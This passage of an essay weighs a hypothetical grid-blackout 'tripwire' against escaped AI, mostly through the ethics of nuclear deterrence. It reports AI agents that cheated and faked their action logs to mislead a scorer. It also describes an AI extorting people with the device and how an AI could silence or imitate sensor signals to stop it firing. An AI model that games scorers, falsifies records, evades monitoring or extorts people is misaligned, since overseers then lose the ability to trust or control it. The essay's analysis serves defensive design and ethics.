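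Insiders may know how to set off a tripwire and how to stop anyone from intervening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used the door's lock to keep the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board. Requiring two people for every change to a tripwire would make it harder for an insider to set it off. But measures that prevent an AI from stopping the countdown also make it harder for people to stop one that an insider has started.

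An AI could also use the device for extortion. Suppose people value a ruinous blackout at −1,000, and an AI with copies abroad threatens to cause one unless they make a concession they value at −50. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that it can and will do so, refusing has an expected value of −100, so they do better to give in. The AI can then make another demand. People could end the extortion by dismantling the tripwire, but the AI may have made the threat to get them to do that.

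These attackers might not need to deceive a sensor. If the trigger is an AI copying itself to an unlicensed server and ignoring orders to stop, a criminal could download a freely available model and instruct it to do that. The alarm would be accurate under the rule even if the model were harmless. Schelling advised tying a threat to visible acts, which makes the threat clearer but also lets attackers know which acts to stage.

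### Faking a signal and hiding one

The device can fail if someone fakes a signal, which makes it fire when no AI has escaped, or if an AI hides a signal, which prevents it from firing when it should. Protecting against one of these failures often weakens protection against the other.

Suppose a device has *n* sensors and fires when *k* of them report an escape. An attacker has to control *k* sensors to fake an escape, while an AI has to silence *n* − *k* + 1 to hide one, leaving fewer than *k* to report it. With three sensors and a two-thirds vote, each attack requires control of two. If all three must agree, faking requires three but hiding requires only one. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so the designer can make both attacks harder only by adding sensors. The extra sensors help only if the attacker can't take them all over with the same method.

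Unlike an ordinary tripwire, a dead man's switch fires when a reassuring signal stops. An attacker who wants to trigger it only has to block the signal, for example by cutting a cable or jamming a radio. An AI that wants to keep it from firing has to imitate the signal. Cryptographic signatures make imitation much harder, but they don't stop an attacker from blocking the signal. They are also limited in ordinary sensors, where they can prove which sensor sent a report but not that the report is true.

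The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions to check whether they had cheated. So they developed a way to hide commands the computer ran by making the record show different ones. METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all in small tests. The agents could fake new entries, but METR found no case in which they had managed to erase old ones.

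OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its scorers and monitors see, but METR found altered output in the records OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different copy. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and could not rule out subtler tampering. The steps the tampering agents took to set up the fakes, and their reasoning about them, remained visible. A tripwire's designer therefore has reason to keep a permanent log on equipment the AI can't reach, and to have the sensors look for signs of tampering as well as signs of escape. But if a sign of tampering alone could fire the device, an attacker would have another signal to fake.

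## Whether it is ethical to build such a device

A government that builds a doomsday tripwire accepts in advance that it may kill many of its own people. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers studied the similar problem of whether a country may threaten nuclear retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. Their arguments apply only partly to a tripwire, because nuclear deterrence threatens an enemy's people, while a tripwire would mostly kill the people it was meant to protect.

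### Intending to do wrong

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race. Yet forming the intention would probably prevent the attack without hurting anyone. Kavka concludes that forming an intention can be right even when carrying it out would be wrong.

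This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle fits many ordinary judgments. A man who is about to commit a murder is no better a person because his victim dies of a heart attack first. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because people form it to prevent the situation in which they would act on it. It also changes what the enemy does, and a moral judgment has to take that effect into account.

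He assumes that when the stakes are enormous, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to preventing great harms that involve serious injustice, and to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez make the absolute case against deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They hold that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong, whatever it might prevent, and that being willing to do it is wrong too. An earlier article, *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (Grisez, 1982), compares deterrence to the threat made by a terrorist who carries a bomb and will set it off if nobody meets his demands. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but Grisez considers him a murderer already.

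Leaders cannot escape this argument by secretly deciding never to retaliate, because submarine crews and many others would still have to be ready to fire, as *The New York Review of Books* explains in its review of the 1987 book. Finnis and his co-authors accept that giving up the deterrent might leave the West under Soviet domination, and they don't claim that this would be a better outcome. They argue that avoiding it cannot justify a willingness to murder. Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, finds their argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He says they mistake a rule of war that grew out of history and prudence for an absolute moral law.

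McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks the argument about intentions is the wrong reason to oppose it. If the ban on wrongful intentions has exceptions, good enough results could outweigh it. If it has none, keeping the peace for decades by deterrence is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, a conclusion he finds absurd.

He imagines two countries that face the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have moral doubts and have not decided, and the enemy senses this. Suppose that over some period Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance of retaliating if it is, while for Incertia the figures are 10 and 50 per cent. Despite its leaders' moral doubts, Incertia then has a 5 per cent chance of launching its weapons and killing millions of people, more than five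 times Sinceria's 0.9 per cent chance.

McMahan's alternative principle is that it is generally wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks its being done in one's name. The principle is not absolute, so its force depends on how large the risk is and what would happen without the policy.

### Handing the decision to a machine

People cannot form intentions at will, as the toxin puzzle shows, so Kavka thinks a good leader might have to become a worse person, perhaps through some kind of re-education, before sincerely threatening a wrongful retaliation. But he notes that a defender could instead let vengeful people or a machine decide whether to retaliate. Using a machine seems to spare leaders from having to become worse people, since no crew has to be ready to kill and the president can remain as scrupulous as before.

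In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) quotes an objection from the philosopher Douglas Lackey. Lackey argues that if an act would be wrong in certain circumstances, it is also wrong to build a device that would force you to do it, provided there is a real chance that those circumstances will arise. Dworkin opposes nuclear threats himself, but he says Lackey's argument begs the question against Kavka, who would accept such a device if the risk were low enough.

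A machine also removes the chance to show mercy. In *The Doomsday Machine* (Alexander, 1980), a castle owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat. The trespasser had fair warning, but the owner could call the crocodiles off with a whistle. Alexander asks whether he must do so, and remarks that if he must, people have a great incentive to build devices they cannot call off. That seems a poor excuse for building one, since an owner who threw away the whistle to avoid having to use it would still be responsible for the death.

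Alexander thinks that if a sheriff is allowed to set up an automatic gun against trespassers, he is probably also allowed to fire it at them by hand. By the same reasoning, if it would be wrong for an official to order a blackout, it is wrong to build a machine that will cause one, unless the machine does some good that the official could not.

Such a device might do some good by deterring an attack. Suppose a third country facing Sinceria's enemy installs a machine that always retaliates, and this reduces the chance of an attack to 0.5 per cent. The country's chance of launching is then also 0.5 per cent, lower than in either of the other countries. But if the machine also has a 1 per cent chance of going off by accident, the total chance of a launch rises to about 1.5 per cent, and Sinceria's human leaders are safer.

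Kavka distinguishes between deliberately risking a death, as a driver does when speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, and risking that one will later kill deliberately, as a gentle young man does when he joins a violent gang. A government that trains officials to order a useless blackout takes a risk like the young man's, while one that builds a machine to do it takes a risk like the driver's. The members of the second government need not want anyone to die, but they are responsible for the danger they create. Since hundreds of legislators, engineers and contractors would share that responsibility, each might feel very little of it. A law could counter this by requiring one named official to certify every year that the device was still worth its risks.

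### When the deaths are a side effect

Kavka's paradox applies to a tripwire only when the blackout would be useless, for example because the AI had already spread beyond the grid. If a blackout would save humanity, ordering it could be right, so intending to order it need not be wrong.

A tripwire also differs from a nuclear deterrent in that its threat does not depend on killing people. Grisez quotes an official American statement that retaliation would be "focused on Soviet values", meaning people and property rather than military forces. The prospect of those deaths was supposed to help frighten Soviet leaders. A tripwire threatens an AI with the loss of its computers and electricity, and the resulting deaths of hospital patients add nothing to that threat.

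Catholic moral theology developed the doctrine of double effect for acts that do both good and harm. In its usual form, such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The harm is not the means of achieving the good.
- The good is important enough to justify the harm.

A pilot may meet these conditions if he bombs an arms factory knowing that the explosion will kill people next door, but not if he bombs the neighbours' homes to frighten their government.

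Dworkin distinguishes the two kinds of plan by comparing two imaginary defences, each of which can turn back half of an enemy's missiles. Kavka's "autoretaliator" sends them to the enemy's cities. The "bounce-back" returns them to wherever they came from, which is often near a city, so it might kill just as many people. If the enemy moved its people away from the danger, the owner of the autoretaliator would have to aim at them again to maintain the threat, but the owner of the bounce-back would not have to change anything, because that plan never depended on civilians being at risk.

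If a tripwire's threat is aimed at an AI, patients' deaths are not the means of deterrence, because the threat to the AI would be just as strong if every hospital and every patient on a ventilator had reliable backup power. But a tripwire might also deter AI developers, who live in the society that would lose power. If its designers were counting on developers' fear for their families, better-protected hospitals would weaken the threat, and the deaths would be part of the plan. The same would be true of a device meant to deprive an AI of the human workers it needed.

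Many philosophers doubt that intentions can matter this much. McMahan (2009) thinks critics have probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers. Its supporters also disagree about what counts as a side effect. McMahan's earlier paper considers armies that use small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield, knowing this will kill nearby civilians. One study held that anyone who chooses to fight with such weapons aims at those deaths. Others would say the deaths are unintended because the armies would have done just as well if no civilians had been there. People who agree with the study might say that a government that chooses to destroy a whole grid also chooses the deaths that follow.

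Even on the view most favourable to the builders, double effect answers only the objection that they are using people's deaths as a tool. The builders still have to show that the harm is necessary and proportionate. The harm is unnecessary if a less destructive device would work about as well, as it probably would when all the AI's servers are in known buildings.

Proportion is a separate test. Dworkin asks whether a country may deflect a missile from a city of 80,000 people if the missile will then fall on the city of 8 million that launched it. He leaves the question open, but good intentions clearly do not settle it. The builders of a tripwire would similarly have to compare the deaths a blackout would cause with the deaths it would probably prevent, and allow for the chance of a false alarm.

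### A supreme emergency declared in advance

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders may override the rules protecting civilians in a "supreme emergency", but only as a last resort against a danger that is imminent and exceptionally horrifying. He thought Britain was in such danger when it faced defeat by Nazi Germany and bombed German cities. Even then, in his view, the victims keep their rights, and the leaders who override them are guilty of a wrong.

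Walzer made this exception for deliberate attacks on civilians, so people who regard deaths from a blackout as a side effect might think they don't need it. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, says that leaders in such an emergency may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives, as long as they foresee the deaths but don't intend them. But Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people. If so, a tripwire's builders should consider Walzer's conditions whether or not they intend any deaths.

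**Gravity** is the easiest condition to meet. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* discusses whether a society's own destruction would be enough or whether something larger must be at stake. Human extinction would qualify either way, but an AI that only stole money or broke into companies would not.

**Imminence** is harder to satisfy, because the government builds the device years before any emergency. A defender could reply that the danger needs to be imminent only when the device goes off, just as builders install sprinklers long before a fire. But the trigger would have to detect an emergency from signs chosen years earlier. The device is also dangerous from the day someone arms it. If it fires wrongly once in 50 years on average, the chance of at least one false firing in 20 years is about one in three. Arming it only in a crisis would come closer to meeting Walzer's condition.

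The requirement of **last resort** applies both to firing the device and to building it. A trigger can check whether two shutdown orders have failed, but not whether an engineer has just thought of a third method. A government has not run out of alternatives to building a tripwire as long as it can still pay for better shutdown controls, hold drills or negotiate limits on dangerous AI.

Walzer extended his argument to nuclear deterrence, which countries maintain for decades. McMahan quotes his claim that "we threaten evil in order not to do it" and calls it absurd, since a country that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them. Likewise, a country without a tripwire cannot black itself out by setting one off. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, argues that Walzer's exception is defensible because it is tightly limited. An emergency that lasts as long as people have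 powerful AI would be hard to fit within those limits.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

Dworkin suggests asking whether we could justify a risk to the people who bear it. Some people argue that pedestrians can accept the danger from cars because they benefit from cars. Dworkin replies that nobody would accept an institution that killed the same number of people on purpose. If deaths from a tripwire are a side effect, its builders can try the argument about cars, but they would have to show that each person is safer overall with the tripwire.

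The invented values in the earlier break-even test show how hard this is. The device reduced everyone's yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, after allowing for the catastrophes it might cause. It also misfired once every 50 years, killing 1 million people each time. Suppose all the victims live in the country that built it, which has 300 million people.

| Person | Chance of dying in a misfire | Change in yearly risk of death, in percentage points |
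|---|---|---|
| Someone abroad whom the blackout does not affect | None | −0.005 |
| An average citizen | 1 in 300 | +0.002 |
| A patient on a ventilator with poor backup power | 1 in 2 | +0.995 |
| The same patient with very good backup power | 1 in 1,000 | −0.003 |

The device saves lives worldwide, but it makes the average citizen of the country that built it slightly less safe. The patient with poor backup power takes on an extra risk of almost 1 per cent a year, mostly for the benefit of strangers, and she could reasonably refuse it. If her backup power were very good, she would gain from the device, like most other people in the world.

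Even a theory that tolerates extreme threats would protect this patient. Alexander imagines a satellite that instantly kills anyone who knowingly commits a crime, including deliberately overstaying a parking space. He argues that this would not be excessive if the victims had no right to do what they did and had fair warning. Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, objects that legal punishment is a public measure even when a machine inflicts it, unlike a private moat or fence. But whoever is right about criminals, the patient has done nothing wrong, and warning her is useless if she cannot avoid the danger.

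People in other countries have a further complaint, because they could not vote on the tripwire even though they might depend on the same grid, buy medicines from the country that lost power or use its datacentres. Dworkin doubts that anyone had the evidence during the Cold War to show that American nuclear weapons made Soviet citizens safer too, by preventing a conventional war. He also thinks that people can reasonably make such an argument only to members of their own community, because those at risk need some control over the power that others use for their supposed good.

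On the other hand, he accepts that a bounce-back defence could send missiles onto Switzerland, because the Swiss are no more innocent than the civilians of the country that attacked. This suggests that being a foreigner does not by itself protect someone from a justified risk. But a tripwire creates a new danger, and might do so when nobody has attacked, whereas the bounce-back only redirects a danger that an attacker has created.

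A foreign government might also use the builders' argument against them. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the exception too. If they could, a neighbour whose hospitals would fail in the blackout could claim its own emergency to justify sabotaging the device.

### Who could authorise it

A tripwire can deter only if the government announces it, which also allows voters to approve it. Voters could not have approved the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, because it was secret. But voters who support a tripwire also share responsibility for it. McMahan argues that citizens who support a nuclear deterrent authorise their leaders to intend to use it. They cannot assume their leaders are bluffing, because no politician could run for office on a promise to bluff.

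Suppose a president has sole control of the weapons and is certain never to use them. He points out that she might have a duty to keep up the bluff, since it would protect millions of people at no risk of a launch, yet under McMahan's own principle her citizens could not rightly support the policy. A fake tripwire would raise the same problem. Empty boxes under the transformers would kill nobody, but a government could not ask voters to approve them without also telling the AI that they were empty.

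Voters could not know everything about a tripwire, because publishing its wiring diagrams would help an attacker. They could still vote on the conditions that would set it off, a limit on the harm it could do and how long it should exist. Independent inspectors with full access could then check whether the device matched what voters had approved.

A majority's approval would not count as the consent of everyone who might die. Democracies impose risks on minorities when they set speed limits or build chemical plants, for example, but people can usually campaign to change those decisions. It is difficult to give them that option with a tripwire, because a device that a legislature could repeal overnight would be a weak commitment, while one that nobody could repeal would let one generation of voters endanger the next. As a compromise, the device could lapse every four years unless a newly elected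 legislature renewed it, and any earlier repeal could take effect after a six-month delay. An AI could wait for the device to lapse, but citizens would always have a chance to remove it within a few years.

A tripwire could be unethical even if it were properly approved. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines the main arguments that countries have given for acquiring nuclear weapons, including democratic legitimacy and supreme emergency, and finds most of them badly flawed. He proposes a strict standard based on the rules for when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A similar standard for tripwires would require a just purpose, a reasonable chance of success and proportionate harm, as well as approval by a legitimate authority.

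### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If human extinction would be bad enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it might seem to justify almost anything. A device that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. By that arithmetic, a government could justify killing 7,000 people for certain to build it. If ten million billion people could live in the future, reducing the risk by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives. The same reasoning could support putting a camera in every home or bombing every chip factory.

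Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return, and however little you believe him, he can always promise a larger one. Kavka's argument is vulnerable to this objection because he judges acts by their expected results when the stakes are high. Walzer's is less vulnerable because it requires the danger to be imminent, which a very remote danger is not.

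The tripwire's benefit depends on how much it would reduce the danger from AI. If it would work in only one takeover in 100,000, its benefit is tiny even when the danger is large. So it is not enough for a defender to reply that the danger is not tiny, even though many people think an AI catastrophe is more likely than the house fires they insure against.

Ignoring small chances also leads to absurd results. Suppose a government disregards any risk below one in a million. A company could then run 1,000 experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, and the government would ignore all of them. Together, the experiments would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of killing everyone.

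The critic can answer that tiny chances count on both sides. As with the break-even test, counting future people doesn't help if nobody can tell whether the device is more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it. Dworkin complains that people who do such calculations usually choose their probabilities more or less arbitrarily, and he quotes a State Department official who had "never seen a calculation" despite hearing years of talk about calculated risk.

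Grisez would reject weighing these evils against each other, because he thinks evils so different have no common scale. In his view, people choose first and then call their choice the lesser evil. However, his absolute rule forbids only choosing to kill the innocent. If deaths in a blackout are a side effect, he too would need a way to decide how many deaths a small chance of survival could justify.

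Neither side has a complete answer, but a government can be cautious without one. The deaths from a blackout are fairly predictable. If the case for the device fails when someone lowers a guessed probability from one in a billion to zero, it is too weak to justify those deaths.

### What each view would require

These moral views would set different conditions before a government could build a tripwire.

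| View | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Only results matter | Good evidence that the device would save more lives than it took, including any it took by provoking an AI, and would do better than milder measures |
| It is wrong to risk doing wrong (McMahan) | A very low chance of a wrongful firing, and a much worse outlook without the device |
| Killing the innocent is always wrong (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez) | The threat must not depend on anyone's death, even when its target is an AI company |
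| Double effect | The same, and the harm must also be necessary and proportionate |
| Supreme emergency (Walzer) | The device stays disarmed until a society's survival is in imminent danger and other measures have failed |
| Risks need a justification to each person (Dworkin) | Everyone at risk is safer overall or has agreed, and affected countries have a say |

All of them give a government reason to protect people who depend on electricity before it arms the device. Patients on ventilators, oxygen machines or dialysis would need backup power, and hospitals and waterworks would need enough fuel to outlast the blackout. Batteries might be enough for a blackout of a few hours, but if the device destroyed transformers, the government would have to build small local grids that could run without the national one. It would also have to keep large computers off those grids, or an AI could use the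 power too.

This protection would be expensive, but it would not weaken the threat to the AI. If the designers objected that it would, they would be admitting that the threat relied on people dying.
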